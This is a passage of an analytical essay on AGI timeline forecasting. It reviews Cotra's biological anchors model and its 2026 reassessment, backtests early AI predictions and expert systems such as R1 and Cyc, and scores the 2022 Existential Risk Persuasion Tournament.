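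This matters more if algorithms improve quickly. Twenty years of progress reduces the required computation about 190-fold if algorithms improve by 30% a year, and more than three billion-fold if they improve threefold each year.

Carl Shulman, a longtime AI forecasting researcher, defended the focus on computation in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. Progress in AI comes from computation, researchers' labour and time. Computation has grown by many orders of magnitude, while labour has grown by only a few. By his reading of the evidence, hardware also accounts for more of the progress. He concluded that forecasters should model all three but give computation the most attention, because it changes the most.

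Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, answered that algorithms change even if the number of researchers stays constant, because researchers keep finding new ones. She asked whether anyone could scale up ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, until it competed with GPT-3.

Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested how both of them could be right. Each algorithm improves with more computation within a certain range, and beyond it the returns fall off steeply. Within an old algorithm's range, a newer one may be only modestly better. Its main advantage is that it keeps improving with amounts of computation the old one could not use. For example, transformers do worse than older networks at small scales and better at the scale of today's models.

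Christiano's figures for computer chess fit this account. Modern software could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computation the winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of well over a thousand, so hardware looks more important. But for reaching the 2015 standard of play, software looks far more important, because 1995 programs could hardly reach that level on any computer.

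Xu's account supports extrapolating from computation only if researchers keep finding algorithms with wider ranges in time to use the new hardware. He thinks they do, at a fairly predictable pace. Kosoy doubted that one smooth relationship between computation and performance would persist across very different algorithms. Her doubt is a serious problem for Cotra's first input, the amount of computation AGI would take with 2020 algorithms. If the range of those algorithms ends well short of AGI, this amount may have no sensible value. Kokotajlo thought $10^{35}$ operations would probably be enough, and reported that Cotra gave this about an even chance.

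Christiano also complained that Yudkowsky named no method with a better record. That complaint is fair, because Yudkowsky's objection is a reason to trust brain-based dates less, but forecasters can't derive a date from it.

### Scoring the model in 2026

*AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026). He thinks she was right that computation would drive progress and that progress would be measurable, but he no longer finds a median in the 2050s plausible. Because nobody has built AGI yet, he can compare her inputs with events but her result only with newer forecasts. If AGI arrived in the early 2030s, that would count against her model without strictly refuting it, since the model gave a 10% chance by 2031.

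Alexander draws on John Crox's 2025 report card on Tom Davidson's later model, which added AI's contribution to AI research. The biggest error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra and Davidson assumed to be about 30% a year. Epoch AI's estimate was about 200%, or a tripling. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates close to that pace, with the computation needed for a given result halving every six to eight months. These estimates agree less than they seem to, because one is based on training and another on the prices of AI models.

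Cotra had little evidence and relied on the OpenAI image-recognition study that Davidson also used, whose result amounts to an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed a slower pace for a transformative model because researchers could not yet work on one directly, as they could on image-recognition scores. According to Alexander, later research found that the measured pace can differ by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard ones. The OpenAI study measured progress on an easy task, matching a 2012 result. Cotra said she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

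#### How much the error matters

Effective compute has to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude to get from GPT-3, at roughly $10^{23}$ operations, to a typical requirement of $10^{35}$. If it grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the wait is:

$$\text{years} = \frac{12}{\log_{10} g}$$

Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6-fold growth a year, but that actual growth was 10.7-fold. The formula gives about 22 years at the expected rate, so AGI would arrive in 2042, and about 12 years at the actual rate, so it would arrive in 2032.

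However, 3.6 is also Alexander's figure for the actual growth in physical computation, which he multiplies by 3.0 for better algorithms to get 10.7, so its use for Cotra's and Davidson's assumption is probably a mistake. Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 imply that spending grows 1.41-fold a year, operations per dollar 1.32-fold and algorithmic efficiency about 1.3-fold, for a combined 2.4-fold. Crox puts the growth in Davidson's original model at about 2.5-fold. At 2.4-fold a year, growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 32 years, which gives 2052, Cotra's actual median. The exact match is partly luck, because she expected faster growth before 2025 and slower growth once spending reached its limit.

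The next table applies both growth rates to each anchor, starting from the $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations used to train GPT-3 in 2020 and assuming each rate stays constant.

| Anchor | Year reached at 2.4-fold growth | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2032 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 2042 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2045 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 2049 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2056 | 2033 |
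| Evolution | 2066 | 2037 |

At the faster rate, developers passed the lifetime anchor around 2024 without producing AGI, so Cotra was right to give it little weight. Choosing a long horizon instead of a short one changes the date by only five years, compared with 14 at the slower rate. But the dates after 2030 are probably too early, because spending can't keep growing at its recent pace.

Alexander argues that the anchors hardly affected the result, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel and leave an average near the most plausible one. That is true of the average, but the 14-year gap shows that choosing a single anchor would have mattered a lot in 2020. He also thinks METR's results rule out the short-horizon anchor, since AI can already do tasks that take people seconds and is not yet AGI. This confuses the two kinds of horizon, because today's models learned mostly from very short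 lessons and can still complete long tasks.

#### Was it only one wrong number?

Alexander suggests that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current ones. In the simple calculation above, that correction moves the date from 2052 to 2036. Correcting only the growth in physical computation moves it almost as far, to 2038. Cotra's projection of computation was good up to 2025, since she expected a run of about $4 \times 10^{26}$ operations that year. So far, she has been wrong about the slowdown she expected afterwards.

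Alexander also reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's figures. But in Crox's own calculation, the faster growth moved the date for full automation only from 2040 to late 2034. He got the rest of the change by cutting the computation required about 5,000-fold, to $2 \times 10^{32}$ operations, because he judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Since that estimate isn't based on the brain, the corrected forecast supports Cotra's way of projecting effective compute more than her biological anchors.

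By 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had identified a more general fault. The model gave a range for the computation required but single values for the pace of algorithmic progress and the fall in prices. If Cotra had allowed algorithmic progress to range from 30% to 200% a year, the same arithmetic would have produced dates from 2036 to 2052, and she would have had to give much more probability to the 2030s.

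A model this sensitive can also reflect what its user already believes. Kokotajlo, who then thought everyone should forecast with some version of Cotra's framework, recalls replacing her parameters with his own and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same method yields 2030 as easily as 2050, the intuition probably comes before the parameters. But Kokotajlo recalls that playing with the model changed his intuitions.

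One reader of Alexander's review suspected that social pressure had pushed Cotra towards a respectable date. Alexander answered that Cotra had little room to adjust the number because only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed. His answer is only partly convincing, because Cotra herself chose to assume slower progress than the study found, and that choice accounts for about seven of the 32 years in the simple calculation. Just two years later, she also moved her median to 2040 for several other reasons. None of this shows that she was biased, but anyone using such a model should publish the dates that other reasonable inputs would give.

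### Did the method change?

Yudkowsky also expected AGI before the 2050s because, if deep learning was going to take that long, researchers would probably find a better method first. A rebuttal posted on the forum LessWrong three days after Alexander's review argues that Yudkowsky was right, and cites reasoning models as the kind of change he meant. Each main version of GPT up to GPT-4 had used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 used only two or three times as much as GPT-4, by one estimate, but AI still improved quickly because the new models could do more computation while answering. Cotra's model counts only training compute, so it leaves out this source of improvement.

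The rebuttal concedes that reasoning models feel like a smaller change than the transformer was. A reader objected that the boost from them was worth about two years of progress but can't continue for long, because a model that thinks for long enough costs more than hiring a person. Even so, the rebuttal identifies a real weakness in forecasts of this kind, which is that training compute can become a worse measure of progress while deep learning itself continues.

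Alexander draws the opposite conclusion from the same events. He counts only two changes in the trend of AI progress so far, the faster growth of training runs from about 2010 and the arrival of reasoning models. He thinks the second is too small to matter much over twelve orders of magnitude, and nothing like the breakthrough he had understood Yudkowsky to be predicting. In his view, Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI before 2050, but because deep learning is succeeding early, not because something has replaced it. Alexander's interpretation fits better if a change of method means leaving deep learning, since reasoning models are still a form of it.

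## Testing both kinds of argument on the first AI forecasts and on expert systems

Cotra's forecast is only six years old, so it is too early to say whether its dates were right. Forecasts from the 1950s to the 1980s are old enough to check. Researchers then mostly built AI in other ways, so these forecasts also show what happens to each kind of argument when a popular method turns out to be a dead end.

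### How to run a backtest

A backtest applies a forecasting method to a past date and scores the result. It takes four steps:

1. Choose a date and a question with a clear answer, such as whether AGI will exist within 20 years of 1965.
2. Gather only what a forecaster could have known by that date.
3. Apply the method and write down a probability.
4. Score the probability against what happened, then repeat with other dates and questions.

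The second step is the hardest. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, warn that people who know how events turned out struggle to imagine a different outcome, and misremember their own forecasts as better than they were. Their paper therefore judges only what a forecaster wrote at the time and ignores later explanations. This rule excludes a lot of familiar evidence. For example, a test set in 1984 can't cite the money that expert systems were saving companies in 1986.

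A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave a 67% chance of AGI by 1985 scores 0.45, someone who gave 6% scores 0.004, and someone who thought AGI was impossible scores 0. Because AGI has not arrived, the answer is no for every question about whether it would arrive by a date now past, so scoring only these questions favors whoever forecast the latest date.

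One remedy is to wait until AGI arrives and score each forecast by the probability it gave to that year. The 67% and the 6% both come from Davidson's formula, with different first-trial probabilities. If AGI arrived in 2030, the 67% version would have given that year a probability of 0.18% and the 6% version 0.22%. Their scores would be almost equal, despite differing widely for 1985, and the person who thought AGI impossible would score worst.

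Another remedy is to include goals that people eventually reached. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) distinguishes goals that need only "grind", meaning a lot of hard work, from those that need an unexpected insight. Its example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859. In 2012, Lindy's law would have given an 8% chance of a proof by 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI in November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software that checks proofs, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The 8% forecast would score 0.84. This single case was picked because it succeeded, but it shows that a base rate can also be much too pessimistic.

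Scoring a whole batch of forecasts with mixed outcomes is better still. Armstrong and colleagues did this for Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009, which they split into 172 statements. Nine volunteers judged 42% true or weakly true, even with two extra years for the predictions to come true. Forecasters shouldn't score their own predictions, because investigations that Kurzweil commissioned himself found 102 out of 108 correct in one case and 127 out of 147 in another.

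### The famous forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s

In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original sources on the first AI researchers, whom people often cite as proof that experts in the field always promise too much. He found that these researchers were optimistic, but that some of the best-known quotations exaggerate their optimism.

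Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In his most quoted line, from 1960, he wrote that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage says people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. This argument is only partly convincing, because comparative advantage determines who does a job most economically, and people could have kept it even if machines were able to do everything. Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do still looks like a failed forecast.

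The mathematician I. J. Good gave the clearest dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, within a factor of one and a half (about 1972 to 1989), if it came within a century at all. In 1962 his estimate was 1978. In 1965 he thought a machine far surpassing any human intellect would more likely than not be built before 2000, and by 1970 his estimate was about 1994, give or take ten years.

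Good's reasoning in 1962 shows that technology-agnostic arguments can give early dates. He noted that evolution took billions of years to produce a baby's brain, but that only about a million of those years were in human form. He concluded that most of the work lay in building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, and that getting from there to a baby's would take mainly more money. This argument doesn't depend on how the machine works, so it passes the substitution procedure, but the date it gave was at least 48 years too early.

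Marvin Minsky, another founder, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 at the time and died in 2016, but by saying "might" he committed himself to very little. In 1967 he made a stronger claim, writing that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation.

Minsky probably did not make the most extreme forecast attributed to him. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article is also unreliable in other ways. It calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and describes a robot as able to explore the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said he had believed at the time that AI might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest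 source Muehlhauser found for this statement is from 1981.

#### What other researchers thought

A few famous quotations are a poor sample of what a field believes. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50 years.

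Katja Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer in Michie's survey was 50 years, longer than in almost all later surveys, whose medians were 30 to 40 years. The survey offered only about five options, so some people who would have said 35 years may have chosen 50. But it had 63 respondents by her count (67 by Muehlhauser's), and the main collection of published forecasts has only eleven others from before 1980. She thinks public statements tend to be more optimistic than most researchers' beliefs.

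The respondents did not give probabilities, but if a forecaster in 1972 had used the 27% as the chance of AGI by 1992, the Brier score would be 0.07, much better than the score for a confident forecast of AGI by that date. The 20-to-50-year group's predictions had failed by 2022, unless the language models that appeared around then count as AGI.

### Dreyfus and the other doubters

The case for optimism in the early 1960s included a crude trend. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said that the IBM 704 computer was solving problems about ten times as difficult as those it had solved two or three years before. The hardware was the same, so all the progress came from better programs. But without a scale for difficulty, nobody could extend the trend to a date. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait. John McCarthy, who had co-organized the Dartmouth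 workshop, told him that his picture of computers was static.

The most substantial criticism came from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND. He argued that people use context to resolve ambiguity in language and unconscious processes to recognize objects, in ways that the programs of the time could not match. He also saw a pattern in AI research, in which early success led to grand claims and was followed by unexpected difficulties and disappointment.

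Dreyfus's argument about language and perception is architecture-specific, since it concerns programs that follow explicit rules, while his argument about the cycle of success and disappointment is technology-agnostic. Both held up well. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that Dreyfus was often right for the right reasons. Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics but came to the same view after reading the report.

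Dreyfus went wrong by extending the first argument too far. He suggested that digital computers were near their limit and that researchers should look to nondigital machines. Neural networks running on digital computers now handle ambiguous language well. Muehlhauser notes that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of the day. Read that way, he was right about the methods, but a forecast of when AGI would arrive would also need an estimate of how soon better methods would appear.

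#### Could anyone have known in 1965?

Armstrong and colleagues think a reasonable person would have rejected Dreyfus's analysis at the time, because he was an outsider contradicting experts. The organizers of the Dartmouth workshop, by contrast, included a designer of IBM computers and the founder of information theory. Their plan divided the problem into sensible parts and cited earlier successes. Armstrong and colleagues write that the Dartmouth plan should have been the better forecast by every usual sign of reliability.

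Muehlhauser is more hopeful. He guesses that with under 15 hours of study he might well have believed the optimists, but with over 40 he would probably have sided with the doubters. He admits he can't know this, because he can't read Dreyfus without knowing how the next fifty years went.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, is probably the best evidence for Muehlhauser's view, because he had strong credentials and doubted the methods of the time. In 1961 he suggested that pattern recognition and translation might require a new type of computer that spread each function over many components, much as a neural network does. But two years later he expected no spectacular results from simulated nerve cells for a decade or two, barring a breakthrough in the study of the brain. A forecaster who listened to Shannon would have distrusted the methods of 1965 and had a rough idea of what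 would replace them, but no good way to predict when the replacement would work.

### Ninety-five predictions, and who collected them

Armstrong and Sotala looked for patterns in a database of 257 predictions about AI since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common even between experts. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed looked much the same. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts showed no sign of special skill. The data also didn't support the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the lifespans of 55 forecasters,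 and only 12 of them chose a date within five years of their expected death.

The resemblance between old failed forecasts and newer ones is weaker evidence against the newer ones than it looks. A 1965 forecast of AI by 2050 could not have failed by 2012, so the failed group contains only forecasts with earlier dates. If many people say "about twenty years", they are probably guessing, but this doesn't show that the guess is too early, since someone will eventually say it and be right.

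The collection also draws heavily on a few groups. Muehlhauser sorted a later version with 65 forecasts by individuals and found that 46 came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 by people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had assembled the original data, and the institute's co-founder, Yudkowsky, belonged to the circle of futurists. People who knew more machine-learning researchers might have found forecasts with quite different dates. Treating the 18 futurists' forecasts as independent would repeat the mistake of counting surveys and markets as separate evidence when they all follow the same curves.

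### How an expert system works

Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts still discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Many turned to programs that did one specialist job, such as expert systems. An expert system has three parts: a set of if-then rules, a working memory that holds the facts of the current case, and an interpreter program that applies the rules to the facts.

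R1 was the first expert system to succeed commercially. It checked orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which let customers choose from hundreds of components for its VAX computers. Orders often left out essential parts or combined parts that didn't work together. John McDermott built R1 at Carnegie Mellon University and describes how in *The Formative Years* (1981). Its interpreter compared every rule with the working memory, carried out the action of one whose conditions held, which changed the memory, and then started again. If several rules applied, it chose the one with the most specific conditions. A typical rule, in simplified form, made R1 check for panel space if the next circuit board was a certain kind of terminal connector, had no panel space yet, and fit a free slot. One order took about a thousand such steps.

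McDermott got the rules from manuals and from DEC's specialists. He showed the specialists R1's output, asked what was wrong, and wrote new rules from their answers. The first version had about 250 rules and took three person-months to write. It could handle simple orders, and he guessed that it contained about half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had 750 rules, because the special cases had needed twice as many rules as the basic job.

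In a test on 50 real orders in late 1979, R1 made 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and DEC began using it regularly in January 1980. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) explains that such systems relied mostly on knowledge that experts had put into words and ready-made tactics for using it. Programs that reasoned from first principles were too slow for large real-world problems.

### The strongest case an enthusiast could have made in 1984

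R1 succeeded at a job that DEC had repeatedly failed to automate with ordinary software. It reached a usable standard with less than a person-year of work, and the experts who checked it thought it would probably do better than people, whose attention lapses. In *R1 And Beyond*, a 1984 account from inside DEC, Stephen Polit reports that R1 (which the company called XCON) had by then grown to 2,500 rules and configured every VAX-11 computer that DEC made in the United States.

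An enthusiast could have argued that all expertise consists of such rules, so if people could write them down for configuring computers, they could also do it for medicine, law and engineering, and eventually for the common sense that connects them. Adding rules had improved R1, and money for writing more was arriving quickly. In 1981 Japan had announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. American companies responded by forming a research consortium, and Britain restored the AI funding it had cut in the 1970s.

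Douglas Lenat started Cyc at the consortium in 1984. He thought expert systems failed outside their specialities because they lacked everyday knowledge, such as the fact that people can't be in two places at once. His team planned to enter this knowledge by hand until the system knew enough to learn the rest by reading. In 1986 Lenat estimated that this would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years.

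Those figures are enough to forecast a date the way forecasters now do with time horizons. R1 had grown from 750 rules to 2,500 in about five years, doubling roughly every three years. Reaching 250,000 would take 6.6 more doublings, or about 20 years, so the forecast is 2004. This breaks the rules of a backtest, because the forecast starts in 1984 and Lenat published his estimate in 1986. But it shows that a trend and a target were available for hand-written rules too, and that the result would have looked no stranger than many current forecasts.

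#### Hardly anyone made this argument

Muehlhauser concludes that the boom of the 1980s was mostly about selling narrow products, though it is often cited as an example of failed predictions of AGI. The collection of forecasts includes only three predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated computing power to the level of the brain, and none relied on expert systems. Muehlhauser warns that the collection is incomplete, but his other sources suggest the same thing. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened by comparing intelligent machines to the industrial revolution, but was mostly about how hard it was to get even simple programs to work.

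The case above is a reconstruction, useful for testing a form of argument. It doesn't show that the experts of 1984 were wrong about AGI, since few of them had forecast it. The boom in expert systems reflected the market's hopes for a product rather than a forecast about general intelligence, so it doesn't count as a failed prediction of AGI.

Some researchers openly worried even about the products. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel at the main American AI conference in 1984. Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who built R1) described a worst case he called an "AI Winter". In it, Japan's project would achieve nothing, every start-up would fail and funding would disappear, all within five years. He told the audience that he thought neither this nor a milder version was very likely, though people now often cite the worst case as a prophecy.

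The other panellists were divided. Roger Schank recalled telling a colleague ten years earlier he could solve certain problems within a decade. He had not solved them, and now thought even fifty years might be too few. He had also met a property developer who believed an expert system already contained everything a person knows. B. Chandrasekaran complained that people saw a few working systems and concluded that "all it takes is more of the same", such as running 30,000 rules on faster machines. John McDermott expected disappointed customers to become better informed rather than walk away. When someone in the audience asked for successes besides R1, he named several systems but couldn't say how much money most of them saved.

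### What became of expert systems, the Fifth Generation and Cyc

For a few years the commercial forecasts did well. Muehlhauser quotes a textbook saying that by 1986 R1 was saving DEC an estimated \$40 million a year, though other accounts say \$25 million. The AI industry, including robots, vision systems and specialized computers, grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Software Memories' *AI memories*, an industry observer's recollections, says that the expert-systems business itself never became very large and that the companies selling the technology didn't prosper much.

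R1 also kept growing, and faster than the trend. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that it had reached 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. It still performed well, but it was getting harder to modify, and DEC was rewriting it in a new language. Around the same time, according to A History of AI's *Someone Said This Would Happen*, cheap general-purpose workstations undercut the special computers that AI companies sold, and many firms closed their AI groups. These events matched the milder version of Drew McDermott's scenario.

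The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992. That year, Andrew Pollack reported in *The New York Times* that Japan had spent more than \$400 million and was offering the software free to anyone. The project had built fast parallel machines for logical reasoning, but nothing close to the conversation and translation its founders had hoped for.

Cyc is the most informative failure because it reached its target. In *CYC: A Large-Scale Investment in Knowledge Infrastructure* (1995), Lenat reported about a million hand-written entries after roughly a hundred person-years. This was four times the number of rules he had estimated, though entries and rules may not be directly comparable. When he died in 2023, the system had tens of millions and was still not learning mainly by reading. The extrapolation to 2004 therefore predicted the growth in rules about correctly, or even underestimated it. It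 failed because that number of rules was not enough, and nobody in the 1980s had evidence that it would be.

### The technology-agnostic formula from 1965 and 1984

Davidson's formula needs only the number of years that researchers had already spent trying to build AGI without success, which was nine in 1965 and 28 in 1984. The formula gives the chance of AGI within 20 years as $20/(n+b+20)$, where $n$ is that number and $b$ is one less than the inverse of the first-trial probability. The table gives the results and their Brier scores.

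| First-trial probability | AGI by 1985, from 1965 | Score | AGI by 2004, from 1984 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 67% | 0.44 | 41% | 0.17 |
| 1/50 | 26% | 0.07 | 21% | 0.04 |
| 1/300 | 6% | 0.004 | 6% | 0.003 |
| 0 (AGI is impossible) | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Davidson's central value of 1/300 scores very well and Laplace's rule scores poorly, but the two rows of results are weaker evidence than these scores suggest. In 1965, Laplace's rule would have given a 20% chance of reaching 2004 without AGI, and a first-trial probability of 1/300 would have given 89%. The absence of AGI by 2004 therefore favours 1/300 over Laplace's rule by only a little over four to one. It favours the view that AGI is impossible over Laplace's rule by slightly more.

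The result for 1/300 is also only a qualified success, because Davidson designed the method in 2021, knowing that AGI had not yet arrived. He had good reasons for a low first-trial probability, but he might have picked a different number in 1965.

A forecaster in 1965 might well have chosen a different reference class. Physicists had split the atom in 1938, and the first nuclear bomb exploded less than seven years later. The United States had recently set out to land people on the moon within the decade. Someone who took such projects as typical and expected a median wait of 20 years from the start would have given AGI a 41% chance by 1985. That forecast is as technology-agnostic as Davidson's and scores 0.17. Most of the method's success in this test comes from choosing a low first-trial probability, and hindsight could have influenced that choice.

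The formula would also have responded to the boom if the forecaster had counted research effort instead of years. Suppose that in 1984 they expected the field's total effort to grow tenfold by 2004. At one trial for every 4% increase, this would add 59 trials and give a roughly 12–16% chance of AGI by 2004. The boom would have more than doubled the estimate even though expert systems were not leading to AGI. This forecast is still much more moderate than the extrapolation from R1, but it shows that hype can affect a technology-agnostic forecast through its inputs.

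### Telling a dead end from a method that scales

Could anyone in 1984 have found out that expert systems would not lead to AGI? The obvious experiment is to add rules in batches, test the system on new cases after each batch, and measure how quickly the errors fall.

R1 would probably have passed this test on its own task, configuring computers. With 750 rules it made 12 mistakes in 50 orders, so at least 76% were right, and by 1986 its accuracy was 95–98%. The two figures come from different products and perhaps different standards, but adding rules seems to have worked well. However, every rule was about configuring computers, and a thousand more would have done nothing for medicine or law. The test therefore needs kinds of cases that nobody wrote rules for, where adding rules would have improved R1's results by close to zero.

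The cost of upkeep was also measurable. If a team can write or revise $W$ rules a year and a fraction $m$ of the existing rules need revision each year, the number of rules $R$ changes at this rate:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = W - mR$$

Growth stops when $R$ reaches $W/m$. At R1's rate of 50% a year, a system of 6,200 rules needs 3,100 revisions a year to stay current, and one of 250,000 rules would need 125,000. Common sense goes out of date more slowly than a product catalogue, so that rate exaggerates the problem for Cyc. But Polit thought in 1984 that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and DEC's staff had needed about a year to learn to do it.

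Another possible test is to remove some rules and see whether the system improves. *Sociopathic Knowledge Bases* (Wilkins and Ma, 1989) showed that it often would in systems whose rules express probabilities, such as those for medical diagnosis. In one example, a rule took surgery and a certain type of infection as evidence for a particular bacterium. It fit 10 of the 23 patients who had the bacterium, but also 8 of the 81 who didn't. Narrowing the rule to neurosurgery reduced the false alarms to two, but gave the rule more weight, making it harder for other rules to override it in those two cases. A set of individually sound rules can therefore perform worse than some of those rules alone, however much computation is available. The paper appeared five years too late for the backtest, but anyone with a library of past cases could have tried the test earlier.

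The simplest test was to run the system on a faster computer. R1 hardly searched, because at each step it had a rule for what to do next and never had to go back and try something else. A machine a thousand times faster would have given the same answers sooner. Sutton's two techniques, search and learning, turn extra computation into better results, and R1 used almost none of either. Software Memories likewise blames the industry's failure partly on systems that couldn't benefit from data.

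Like Davidson's 1/300, these tests are open to the complaint that they are easy to choose in hindsight. But researchers raised most of the underlying points at the time. Chandrasekaran objected to relying on more rules and faster machines. Minsky and Schank told *Fortune* in 1984 that the systems mostly used 20-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical, and that real advances would need new ones.

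A more serious limitation is that neural networks would also have failed these tests in 1984. The networks were tiny and could do very little, and nobody had measured a scaling law for them. A forecaster who demanded a measured return would have been right to dismiss expert systems, but would also have dismissed the approach that later worked. The tests can therefore show that an extrapolation has no support, but not that AGI is far off, because the eventual method may not yet have anything to measure.

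#### Do language models pass?

Language models do much better on these tests than expert systems did. Developers have measured how error on text left out of the training data falls as data and computation increase over many orders of magnitude. Faster computers improve the results as well as delivering them sooner. Nobody has to write a rule for each case, and one model can work on law, medicine and programming. The rise in Remote Labor Index scores suggests that the gains extend to paid work, including design and video.

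The result is less clear for the later stage of training behind reasoning models. This stage needs problems with answers that a computer can check, and people have to create many of these problems or the software that generates them. Progress will depend on human effort, much as R1's did, if every new occupation needs its own set of problems, but not if practice on mathematics and programming also improves judgement in other work. Epoch AI found weak judgement in recent models, which suggests that such practice only partly carries over. A developer could measure this directly by training a model on tasks from some occupations, testing it on others, and checking whether the gains on the untrained occupations grow with more training.

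Even a good result would leave open how much progress is enough, which is the question Cyc failed on. Lenat could count Cyc's entries and watch the number grow, but he had no evidence for how many it needed. Developers of language models have a far better measure of progress than a count of rules, but they still have to guess what level on that measure amounts to AGI.

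## Testing both kinds of argument on forecasts made since 2020

Forecasts from the 1950s to the 1980s could mostly be proved wrong only for being too optimistic, because AGI never arrived. Forecasts made since 2020 can also turn out too pessimistic, because AI has since passed many of the milestones they covered. Nearly all of those milestones are test scores or sums of money, so someone who predicted them accurately may still be wrong about transformative AI.

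### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. They worked in teams, exchanged arguments in writing and could revise their forecasts until the end of October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

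The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that now have known answers. Four of them concerned what AI would be able to do. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
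| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams, from school to professional level) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists gave each outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The four ratios multiply to about 65 to one in the specialists' favour, but the questions weren't independent, since all four depended on how fast language models improved. Treating them as a single piece of evidence reduces the ratio to only two or three to one. The specialists didn't do well either, since they gave an average probability of about 25% to what happened.

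Both groups expected green technology to improve much faster than it did, so neither was pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was \$4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was \$3.50, but the actual price was \$7.50. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate.

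Individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate but still didn't outperform the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The no-change rule would have failed completely on the four AI questions.

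#### Forecasts of compute

Some of the tournament's questions matched inputs to Cotra's model of AI timelines, and Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the forecasts with Cotra's values. The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was \$35 million. GPT-4 had probably cost more than that before the tournament ended. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest run to double every 8.4 years from 2024 to 2050, or grow about 9% a year. It had been growing about 2.4-fold a year.

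Many of the forecasters had estimated the current cost and then applied a modest multiplier. Some had used figures for the price of computation that were so old that they unknowingly predicted future prices above what buyers were already paying. These mistakes are weak evidence about base rates as a method, because someone who applied the same caution to up-to-date figures would have come much closer. Too few AI specialists answered these questions to give a separate result for them.

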